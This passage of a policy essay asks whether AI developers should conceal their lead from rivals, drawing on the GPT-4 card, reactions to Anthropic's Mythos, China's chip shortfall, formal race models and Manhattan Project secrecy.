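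The forecasters predicted that several things would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and "taking a quieter communications strategy" than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. These predictions are unusually direct support for the idea that publicity speeds up rivals, but the card doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and OpenAI called its approach to such forecasts "still experimental". The prediction about delay also isn't purely about alarm, because a later release delays any distillation as well as keeping the news from rivals for longer.

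OpenAI did not wait the further six months that the forecasters considered. It had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and says that it had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before the launch, partly because it worried about acceleration. The launch was not especially quiet, with a live demonstration and immediate access for paying ChatGPT subscribers.

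The GPT-4 technical report shows that OpenAI preferred secrecy against theft to secrecy that avoids alarming rivals. Citing competition as well as safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, which a rival could copy. But it published GPT-4's scores on the bar exam and many other tests, which might alarm a rival.

OpenAI also had doubts about the advice to be quiet. It had learned from recent launches that a quiet strategy could have limited effect, especially when a model offered new abilities that were easy for people to try. It didn't name those launches, though ChatGPT fits the description well. The card adds that GPT-4 would probably affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competitors' products. If so, rivals respond largely to customer demand, which quiet publicity would do little to reduce.

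### The reaction to Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that let companies such as Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase use the model to secure important software. The public received a warning and test results but had no access to the model. If news of a lead speeds up rivals, this announcement should have sped them up.

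OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted security specialists access to its models. But that programme had been running since February, as Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, and public records don't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. By June OpenAI had made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restricted, and Axios reported that it was beating Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI may have planned those changes as early as the winter.

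Ding, an economist who built a formal model of safety warnings that speed up rivals, recommends comparing the date of a response with the computing and release schedules that existed before the news. He would also distinguish efforts to increase capability from purely defensive expansions of access. A company that lets more people use an existing model to repair software has not necessarily sped up its research.

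Several sources show that Mythos worried people in China. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated reactions from that April. Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese security companies were shut out of Glasswing and would have to find and patch flaws themselves, and warned that the technological gap might widen. In June, Li (2026) wrote in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition. Li is an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing. By August, Chinese officials saw the model as a potential offensive cyber weapon and were drafting possible sanctions on American AI firms in case Washington moved first, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

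Part of this alarm came from being denied access. The officials resented that China could not have the model even for ordinary use, and IDC's analysts objected to China's exclusion as much as to the model's power. Anthropic had told China how far ahead it was but withheld the model. A normal release after the announcement might have caused less anxiety, but it would also have given hackers the model.

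It is harder to show that the worry made anyone go faster. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) described security firms and state universities rebuilding their defensive and offensive capabilities with both AI agents and trained specialists. This is the most convincing candidate for a response to Mythos, because it addresses the specific danger Anthropic had announced. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recorded that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, promised in June that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year. Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was reportedly building a rival to Mythos.

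These last two plans are weaker evidence than they seem. Mythos gave ambitious developers a new target, but they would have tried to match the best American model anyway. In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors that self-improving AI would be the biggest trend of the coming year (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). Chinese companies also face domestic competition that *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) called "brutal."

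DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu described the pressure from inside in a September blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He wrote that other companies' models would develop even if he slacked off, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". He was particularly opposed to Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI. Liu is one employee, but his post drew sympathetic coverage in the Chinese press. He sounds much like the rival Kokotajlo predicts, who races regardless.

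Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing in areas other than AGI, partly because of Beijing's priorities. If this is right, premise 1 may be false of Chinese companies but true of their government, which has enormous resources that it has not committed to AGI. A sufficiently frightening announcement might persuade the government to commit them, or it might have little effect on officials who did not think they were in a race to AGI.

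### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, OpenAI made the clearest admission that news had set off a rival's effort. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000.

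According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they started work on all the open ones the same day. When the agents solved a related problem, OpenAI moved more of them onto Navier–Stokes. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, it proved that solutions to the equations can break down.

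OpenAI had been racing against a rumoured result that did not exist. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had in fact solved a version of the problem for fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only after it had finished its own proof and contacted them to propose a joint announcement.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about whether OpenAI had stolen unpublished research from two outside mathematicians. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the mathematicians' work before the pair released it. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. By OpenAI's account, the rumour gave it a reason to attempt the problem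 but almost no help in solving it. The company set some agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite, so it apparently had not heard which answer was right.

This is strong evidence that premise 1 can be true of a leading laboratory. OpenAI was able to redirect computing power within hours, and it says that the rumour was one reason it did. The other was a sudden improvement in a model it had been training since 28 August, which might have led it to try the same problems a few weeks later even without the rumour. The response was also small compared with catch-up investment, such as a government doubling its AI budget. OpenAI moved existing resources onto a mathematical problem for less than a week.

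### Whether a rival short of chips can speed up

China's AI developers may want to go faster but be unable to because they lack the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range.

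More money would not quickly change this. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip, and Chinese factories make very little of it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent computing power abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) left out both when it put their share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent, and falling, at the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, put the rented computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, more than everything Huawei will make that year. It could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

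| How China could get more computing power | Estimate | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Make more Huawei chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | Shortage of memory |
| Rent chips abroad | 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 2.8 million by end of 2027 | American restrictions on remote access |
| Import Nvidia's H200 chips | 3 million would exceed domestic production until at least 2028 | American export rules |
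| Smuggle chips | More than 100,000 in 2024 | Enforcement, and the quantities needed |
| Pool the chips it has | No new chips | Companies that want to keep their own |

The H200 figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Council also says that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of a roughly 25-fold gap, though both agree that China is far behind. Importing and renting chips both depend on decisions made in Washington. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the American government and laboratories moving in November to close off rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation at the same time.

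A shortage of chips limits how much speed a rival can gain from everything else. Suppose that its speed is

*v* = *c*^*a* × *e*^(1 − *a*)

where *c* is its computing power and *e* is its other effort (staff, data, political support), both relative to today, and *a* is between 0 and 1 and measures how much progress depends on chips. An alarmed rival that doubles *e* but can't increase *c* gets these results if it starts 12 months behind:

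| *a* | Speed | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 |

Nobody knows the right value of *a*, but it is probably less than 1 for China. Chinese laboratories have "restructured around the constraint", according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. One drawback is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese-made chips, but a government could pay for more engineers.

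The state could also pool chips, which would raise *c* for one developer without any new production. If it raised a company's share of the country's AI chips from a fifth to two-fifths, the company's computing power would double. An alarmed company could not do this on its own. In one of the fictional scenarios in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the state persuades other laboratories to sign over computing power to Z.ai. Even with pooling, China would have far less computing power than the Americans. Cottier and Bye (2026) found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ChinaTalk cautions that no one has a high-confidence estimate of China's total computing power.

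Investment in factories would take longer to matter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. A memory plant that Beijing approved because of Mythos would not help China's laboratories this year, but it might at the end of the decade. Secrecy to avoid alarming a rival is therefore more useful to a leader who expects a long contest than to one who expects to reach AGI in the next year or two.

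In the short run, a rival that can't buy chips will look for something else it can increase quickly, and stealing or distilling models is an obvious choice. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter export controls, says Chinese models are close behind because of talent, loopholes in the chip rules and large-scale distillation. However much each of these contributes, a leader with a large advantage in chips can reduce the danger of alarming such a rival by improving its security.

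## What models of technology races say about showing a lead

The case for hiding a lead assumes that a rival who learns of it will speed up. In mathematical models of technology races, whether this happens depends on the circumstances. A rival who learns of a lead may take more risks, or may instead give up or switch to different work.

In these models each competitor chooses between a few actions, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would want to change only its own. Nobody has calibrated any of the models below to AI, so their percentages illustrate mechanisms and are not forecasts.

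### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

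A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams can't buy more chips or hire more staff, so they can go faster only by dropping precautions.

Suppose that two teams can see each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − η)*s*. Undercutting the leader is therefore not worthwhile as long as

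*s* ≤ Δ / η

The leader takes as many precautions as the size of its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8. One who is ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. A narrow lead is dangerous when both teams know about it, because either could win by being slightly more reckless.

If each team knows only its own capability, it can't tell whether the race is close. A strong team expects to win and can take precautions, while a weak one takes more risks. A reckless team then wins only if all the teams are weak, which is less likely than two of them being close together. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random from between 0 and 4, the formulas give an 8 percent risk of disaster if capabilities are private and 23 percent if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues called this effect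 "the curse of too much information".

In the model, making capabilities public can lower the risk of disaster when the teams are less hostile and precautions matter more relative to skill. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 percent if capabilities are private and 42 percent if they are public. Secrecy may also keep enmity high, since Armstrong and colleagues noted that it can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements.

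The safest case in their model is one in which no team knows even its own capability. That case offers little guidance to a developer deciding whether to announce a lead, because the developer already knows roughly how good its own systems are.

### How much a small advantage matters

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. Two states face the same trade-off between safety and performance, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

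*P* = *e*^(*m* *k*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*m* *k*ᵢ) + *e*^(*m* *k*ⱼ))

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* is decisiveness. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 99 percent at *m* = 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed considerably, and the American and British governments were far more confident that spending on a bomb would produce one. Decisiveness is likely to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Today's AI models seem closer to this case, but no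 one has measured *m* for AI.

Public information has two opposite effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut back on safety. Consider two races in which both states can see each other's capabilities and enmity is 0.9. In the close race they are equally capable. In the lopsided race the leader's capability is higher by 1, so it can take every precaution and still match a laggard that takes none. Solving the model for each race gives these risks of disaster:

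| Decisiveness (*m*) | Close race | Lopsided race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 10% |
| Without limit | 100% | 0% |

In the close race, each state's safety level is the smaller of 2 / (*m*η) and 1. At *m* = 2, cutting safety improves a state's chances of winning so little that both states take every precaution. At *m* = 6, both cut their safety to 0.37. In the lopsided race at *m* = 6, the leader stays completely safe and wins 85 percent of the time. The laggard cuts its safety to about 0.3 to improve its chances, and all the risk comes from the possibility that it wins.

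Averaged over all the capabilities the states might have, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, private information becomes less risky when decisiveness (*m*) rises above 6. Even then, public information need not be much riskier. At the same settings (enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44), Armstrong's formulas for the limiting case of unlimited decisiveness give a risk of 49 percent either way.

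The argument for hiding a lead is therefore strongest when the lead is small and small leads matter a lot. A developer with such a small lead is also the most likely to be wrong about being ahead.

Both models compare a race in which everyone's capability is public with one in which no one reveals theirs. They don't cover a leader who announces its capability while its rival stays silent. The rival would know the size of the gap but the leader would not, so the leader might choose precautions suited to a close race when it was far ahead.

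### Leads that discourage a rival

The formula for *P* also shows why a laggard might give up. A small improvement in performance raises a competitor's chance of winning by *mP*(1 − *P*) per unit. At *m* = 6, this is 1.5 when performance is equal but only 0.015 for a competitor that is behind by 1. The same effort therefore raises the laggard's chance by about a hundredth as much, and if effort is expensive, it may spend its money on something else.

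A leader could benefit from showing such a lead. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a patent race and finds that a firm has an incentive to reveal a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't revealed one and research is costly. Advanced AI research is costly, but a government that considers it vital to national security may be willing to spend almost any amount on it.

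News of a breakthrough can also encourage a rival by showing that the goal is achievable. Ding cites a 2026 model by Shao and colleagues in which reaching a milestone shows both that the technology is feasible and that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose the milestone when the wider lead discourages rivals more than the evidence of feasibility encourages them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar problem for countries deciding whether to race to superintelligence. A pause is rational in more circumstances when countries moderately doubt that anyone can build it. When they are sure it is possible and don't fear a catastrophe enough, the laggard becomes "desperate" and the frontrunner "self-confident". An impressive announcement could therefore make a rival race harder by removing its doubts, even if it also shows that the rival is behind.

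The Soviet Union tried to discourage the United States by boasting about its missiles. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building its own as quickly as it could. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

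Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if Soviet leaders had backed up their boasts with proof. This is not very convincing, because the Air Force already believed it was far behind. A better explanation is that the missile race had no finish line. Being the first to build a hundred missiles did not make the other state's missiles worthless, so catching up was worthwhile however late.

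Showing a lead should discourage rivals less where second place is valuable. A company can still sell the second-best AI model, and a country can still use it for defence. A rival would have more reason to give up if it believed that the first developer to reach some level of AI would win everything and that it could not be first itself.

### Safety warnings that reveal progress

Ding modelled a laboratory that wants to warn people about a danger but would prefer its rival not to learn how advanced the laboratory is. If the laboratory finds evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability, it can publish a warning, which helps defenders prepare, or keep quiet. Publishing takes effort, such as validating the evidence and removing details that would help attackers, and the amount varies from case to case. The rival then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or bring forward its next investment.

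A warning confirms that the hazard is real, which makes rushing look riskier to the rival. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find hazards, so a warning is also some evidence of progress. In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that find none. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way it loses 3, or 6 once the hazard is confirmed. After a warning, the rival therefore breaks even if there is a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced.

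If every laboratory with evidence published it, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always respond by speeding up. Being chased lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by only 1, so advanced laboratories withhold more of their warnings.

Suppose a warning is worth 4 to the laboratory before any losses are subtracted. If the rival sped up after every warning, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that only 44 percent of warnings would come from them, and the rival would not gain by speeding up. If the rival never sped up, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would gain by speeding up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 60.61 percent of public warnings, which brings the share from advanced laboratories to exactly 60 percent. A laboratory that loses 3 from the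 act of publishing then warns the public if it is not advanced and stays silent if it is, even though the evidence of danger is the same.

Ding then considered two ways to get laboratories to issue more warnings. One is to reward them for publishing, which raises the value of a warning from 4 to 7 in the example. The other keeps the value at 4 but adds a confidential channel through which laboratories can warn defenders without the rival finding out. This channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential warning does less good and is worth slightly less to the laboratory (3.75).

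| | Public warnings only | Public only, larger reward | Public and confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a hazard they find | 18% | 33% | 31% |
| Other laboratories that report a hazard they find | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

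The larger reward produces many more warnings, but it makes accidents more likely than if nobody could issue a warning, because the rival now speeds up after every warning. A smaller reward would have reduced the risk, which in this example is lowest when a public warning is worth about 2.5 to the laboratory.

In the model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when there is no outside reward for issuing them, because a laboratory that shares in the damage from accidents will not pay to issue a warning that makes accidents more likely. This reasoning fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people.

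The confidential channel works well even though most advanced laboratories that report a hazard still do so publicly. An advanced laboratory gains 0.25 by going public instead of using the channel, but loses 3 if the rival then speeds up. It will go public only if the chance of that is no more than 0.25 / 3, or 8.33 percent. If the rival sped up more often, every advanced laboratory would use the channel. Public warnings would then never come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would have no reason to speed up. Having the channel available therefore limits how often the rival speeds up, which protects even the laboratories that don't use it.

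Having both channels is also better than having only the confidential one, which on its own would reduce accident risk by 0.125 percentage points in this example. Public warnings reach more defenders, and the rival rarely responds to them once advanced laboratories can use the confidential channel instead.

The share of public warnings that come from advanced laboratories hardly changes across the table, although the rival's behaviour changes a lot. An observer who checked only whether the published warnings were accurate, or how advanced their authors were, would miss the acceleration. To measure it, the observer would need evidence of what the rival did and which warnings laboratories withheld.

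Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up with an advanced laboratory. If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have a reason to publish more of their warnings. The model also leaves out direct evidence of capability. Anthropic's Mythos announcement included benchmark results, so rivals did not have to infer Mythos's capability from the warning alone.

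### Disclosures that also hand over knowledge

A company that describes how its discovery works both reveals its lead and gives away knowledge. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) combines these effects in a model of two firms racing to develop a product. Each firm can build the product slowly with an old technology or look for a faster new one. A firm that finds the new technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep it secret.

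Suppose two firms are racing to build a product, which takes 12 months on average with the old technology. Finding the new technology takes 5 months on average, and building the product with it takes another 3. At the start, both firms should look for the new technology. Once the leader has found it, a rival that keeps looking has a 19 percent chance of finishing first, while one that goes back to the old technology has a 20 percent chance. Kim and Poggi call going back a "fall-back" strategy. A rival can use it only if it knows about the leader's discovery, and otherwise will keep looking for the new technology.

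If the leader patents its discovery, the rival will pay for a licence, but no more than would leave it as well off as falling back. Ignoring running costs, this leaves the leader with 80 percent of the value of the prize. If the leader stays silent and the rival keeps looking, the leader has an 81 percent chance of winning the whole prize. Silence is therefore slightly better for the leader, provided the law would let it go on using the technology if the rival later found and patented it. Without that protection, silence would be much riskier and the leader would patent.

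Kim and Poggi found that firms conceal their discoveries when the prize is large relative to the costs of research and the law strongly protects firms that were already using a discovery in secret. Advanced AI seems to meet the first condition. The second matters less to a developer that expects its rivals to keep their methods secret too. A developer that publishes a method in a paper gives it away for free, which makes secrecy more attractive than in the model.

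In the toy example's terms, a licence lowers the rival's *W* by giving it a better method. News of the leader's discovery also changes the rival's *v* by letting it stop wasting effort, even if it never gets the method and spends no more than before. This reaction differs from the alarm that most advocates of secrecy worry about. The leader would want to keep the rival from making better decisions even if the rival were already working as hard as it could.

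Kim and Poggi count slower innovation as a drawback of secrecy. Someone who thinks that AI is advancing too quickly might consider it a benefit, but the wasted effort would slow the rival while the leader continued at full speed.

### When secrecy hides a pause

Secrecy can also hide information that would make a rival slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. While either firm is pushing the frontier forward, a disaster could end both firms' profits. When the risk is high enough, each firm would prefer to stop if the other did.

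If each firm could see immediately when the other stopped, the race would end at a predictable point, since each would know that its rival would stop too. With a delay, the first firm to stop falls behind and remains exposed to disaster until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops, although there are others in which both do.

The firms may also distrust each other. In a second version, each firm fears that its rival is "crazy" and will never stop whatever happens. Faster detection can then make matters worse before it makes them better. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Racing would lead to disaster after one unit of time on average. The outcome depends on how long a firm takes, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped:

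- If it takes more than about 2.3 units, the two firms can manage to stop together, although they may also race forever.
- Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster.
- Below about 0.6 units, they can stop together again, and a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is likely to keep racing.

When detection is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped faces a long period of danger, so it may be better off stopping at an agreed time. Faster detection shortens that period, so both firms are tempted to wait and neither stops. When detection is faster still, a firm that stops first can expect a willing rival to notice and follow before much harm is done. A modest increase in transparency could therefore be worse than none, while a large one could end the race.

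The result depends on the assumption that stopping is permanent, but developers can restart training after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat of restarting might either prolong a race or help keep both sides honest.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped that assumption and examined undisclosed models. Two firms can either race or "pace", advancing only as quickly as safety research allows. Each firm sees what its rival has built only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly breaks the pace can build a lead during that lag, before its rival finds out and starts to race too.

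The length of the lag matters only when the danger of moving ahead of safety research is moderate. The firms can then sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. If the danger is low, they cannot sustain pacing no matter how short the lag is. If it is high enough, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile, so they can pace regardless of the lag.

This is a serious objection to hiding a lead for anyone who hopes that developers will agree to slow down. Secrecy that avoids alarming a rival also prevents the rival from checking whether the leader is honouring an agreement. But we cannot tell from the model whether a gap of three to nine months, the AI Futures Project's guess for frontier capabilities, would be short enough. The model also assumes that an AI system brings neither profit nor danger before deployment, whereas real developers use their internal systems to speed up research.

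### What theft would change

None of these models includes a rival that steals technology. In Armstrong's model each team's capability is fixed. Kim and Poggi's firms can get the new technology only by finding it or buying a licence. Fudenberg and Koh's firms advance only through their own work, and all have the same maximum speed, which an alarmed rival can't exceed by investing more. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage only as a reason why capabilities might be public, so in their model it reveals who is ahead but doesn't transfer technology.

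Theft matters in their model because it can turn a lopsided race into a close one. At *m* = 6, a leader that is ahead by 1 and reveals its lead faces a 10 percent risk of disaster. If a spy then steals enough to make the two states equal, and both know it, the risk rises to 63 percent. At *m* = 2, the same theft would reduce the risk from 5 percent to zero, because neither state would cut corners in a close race. So when small advantages matter a lot, a leader that hopes to discourage its rival by showing a large lead needs good security to keep that lead large.

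Theft also weakens the case for staying silent. In Kim and Poggi's model, the leader benefits when its rival does not know that it has the new technology. A rival that stole the technology would have the method and know that the leader had it, so silence would no longer help the leader.

Ding's confidential channel has a similar weakness, since the model assumes that the rival never sees the warnings sent through it. If a laboratory expected those warnings to leak, sending them would risk pursuit by the rival while reaching fewer defenders than going public would. An advanced laboratory would then have little reason to use the channel and might go back to saying nothing.

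## Whether a lead can be hidden, and what the hiding reveals

Hiding a lead keeps a rival calm only if the rival does not find out about the lead some other way (premise 2) and does not treat the secrecy itself as a warning (premise 4). The atomic bomb is a good test of both premises because historians have read many of the records of the country that was behind.

### The physicists' halt to publication

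In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade colleagues outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. He feared that Germany might use fission to build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how he nearly succeeded. Several American groups agreed to hold back their results, and leading British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because a mistaken American news release had convinced them that the main result was already public. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look like a real possibility.

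Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks the French results may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. So publication made rivals start work, but this isn't purely an example of alarm, because the neutron count was also a technical result they could use.

A second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee was holding back the sensitive ones. Enrico Fermi had already reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it to sustain a chain reaction. German scientists measured carbon's absorption later that year, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy hydrogen,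 which they never had enough of.

Weart says publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but that may overstate the figure's importance, because Germany never committed much to a bomb. When its armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what the work would need, Heisenberg named a very small sum, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*. Still, the censorship kept a useful fact from a rival that was looking for it.

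### Flerov and the missing papers

The same censorship alerted Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist. He noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start one too.

Flerov was right, but ordinary war work could also have explained the silence. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had moved to other war work. Suppose Flerov initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that an American project existed, and that such a project would stop publication 90 percent of the time. The silence should then have raised his estimate to 82 percent if ordinary war work would stop publication 5 percent of the time, but to only 43 percent if it would do so 30 percent of the time.

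His letter probably did not change much. A 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says it is not clear that the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet intelligence already had better evidence. A spy had passed on the Maud report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Igor Golovin, an associate of Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, recalled that the lack of any American response to a Soviet fission discovery had helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. But his recollection comes from a later book by the American physicist Herbert York, as quoted by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, and nothing in it suggests that the silence sped up Soviet work.

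### What the Soviet Union knew and when it reacted

The Manhattan Project was bad at keeping its secrets from Moscow. Its official history records more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, drawing on historians of the KGB, reports that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of the spies supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test in August 1949.

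The Manhattan Project was much better at keeping secrets from Congress. Only seven or eight lawmakers knew what $800 million of its funding was for, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Congressional leaders hid the money in larger spending bills. When Senator Harry Truman began asking about the expense, the Secretary of War persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

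It would be natural to assume that secrecy against alarm failed along with secrecy against theft. The dates suggest otherwise.

| Date | What reached the Soviet Union | What its government did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | The Maud report: a bomb needs about 25 pounds of enriched uranium | Nothing |
| By September 1942 | Further intelligence, about German work | Stalin ordered a small project |
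| May and June 1945 | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb, from the physicist Klaus Fuchs | The project's leaders asked for 400 more people at its main laboratory |
| August 1945 | News of Hiroshima | Stalin ordered a crash programme, which involved over 600,000 people by 1951 |

Historians differ slightly about how the Soviet project started. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, write that the intelligence reports of 1941 led the Kremlin to take more interest in its nuclear scientists. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Moscow did nothing with the Maud report when it arrived, and that the project Stalin ordered the next year began very slowly. On either account, the Soviet government had known about the Western work for nearly four years before making a full effort to match it.

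The war explains much of the delay. In October 1941 the German army was driving toward Moscow, and few governments in that position would have worried about a weapon that was years away. But in May 1945, after Germany had surrendered, Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, still requested only 400 people. Hiroshima therefore seems to have had an effect that the end of the war in Europe and the stolen documents did not.

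Secrecy may have contributed to the delay by making the stolen reports harder to believe. Beria suspected that the information from Britain was too good and might be a trap. Kurchatov, who read it in late 1942, judged that very good physicists had written it, but he was not allowed to share it with his colleagues. The bombing of Hiroshima removed this doubt by showing publicly that an atomic bomb worked.

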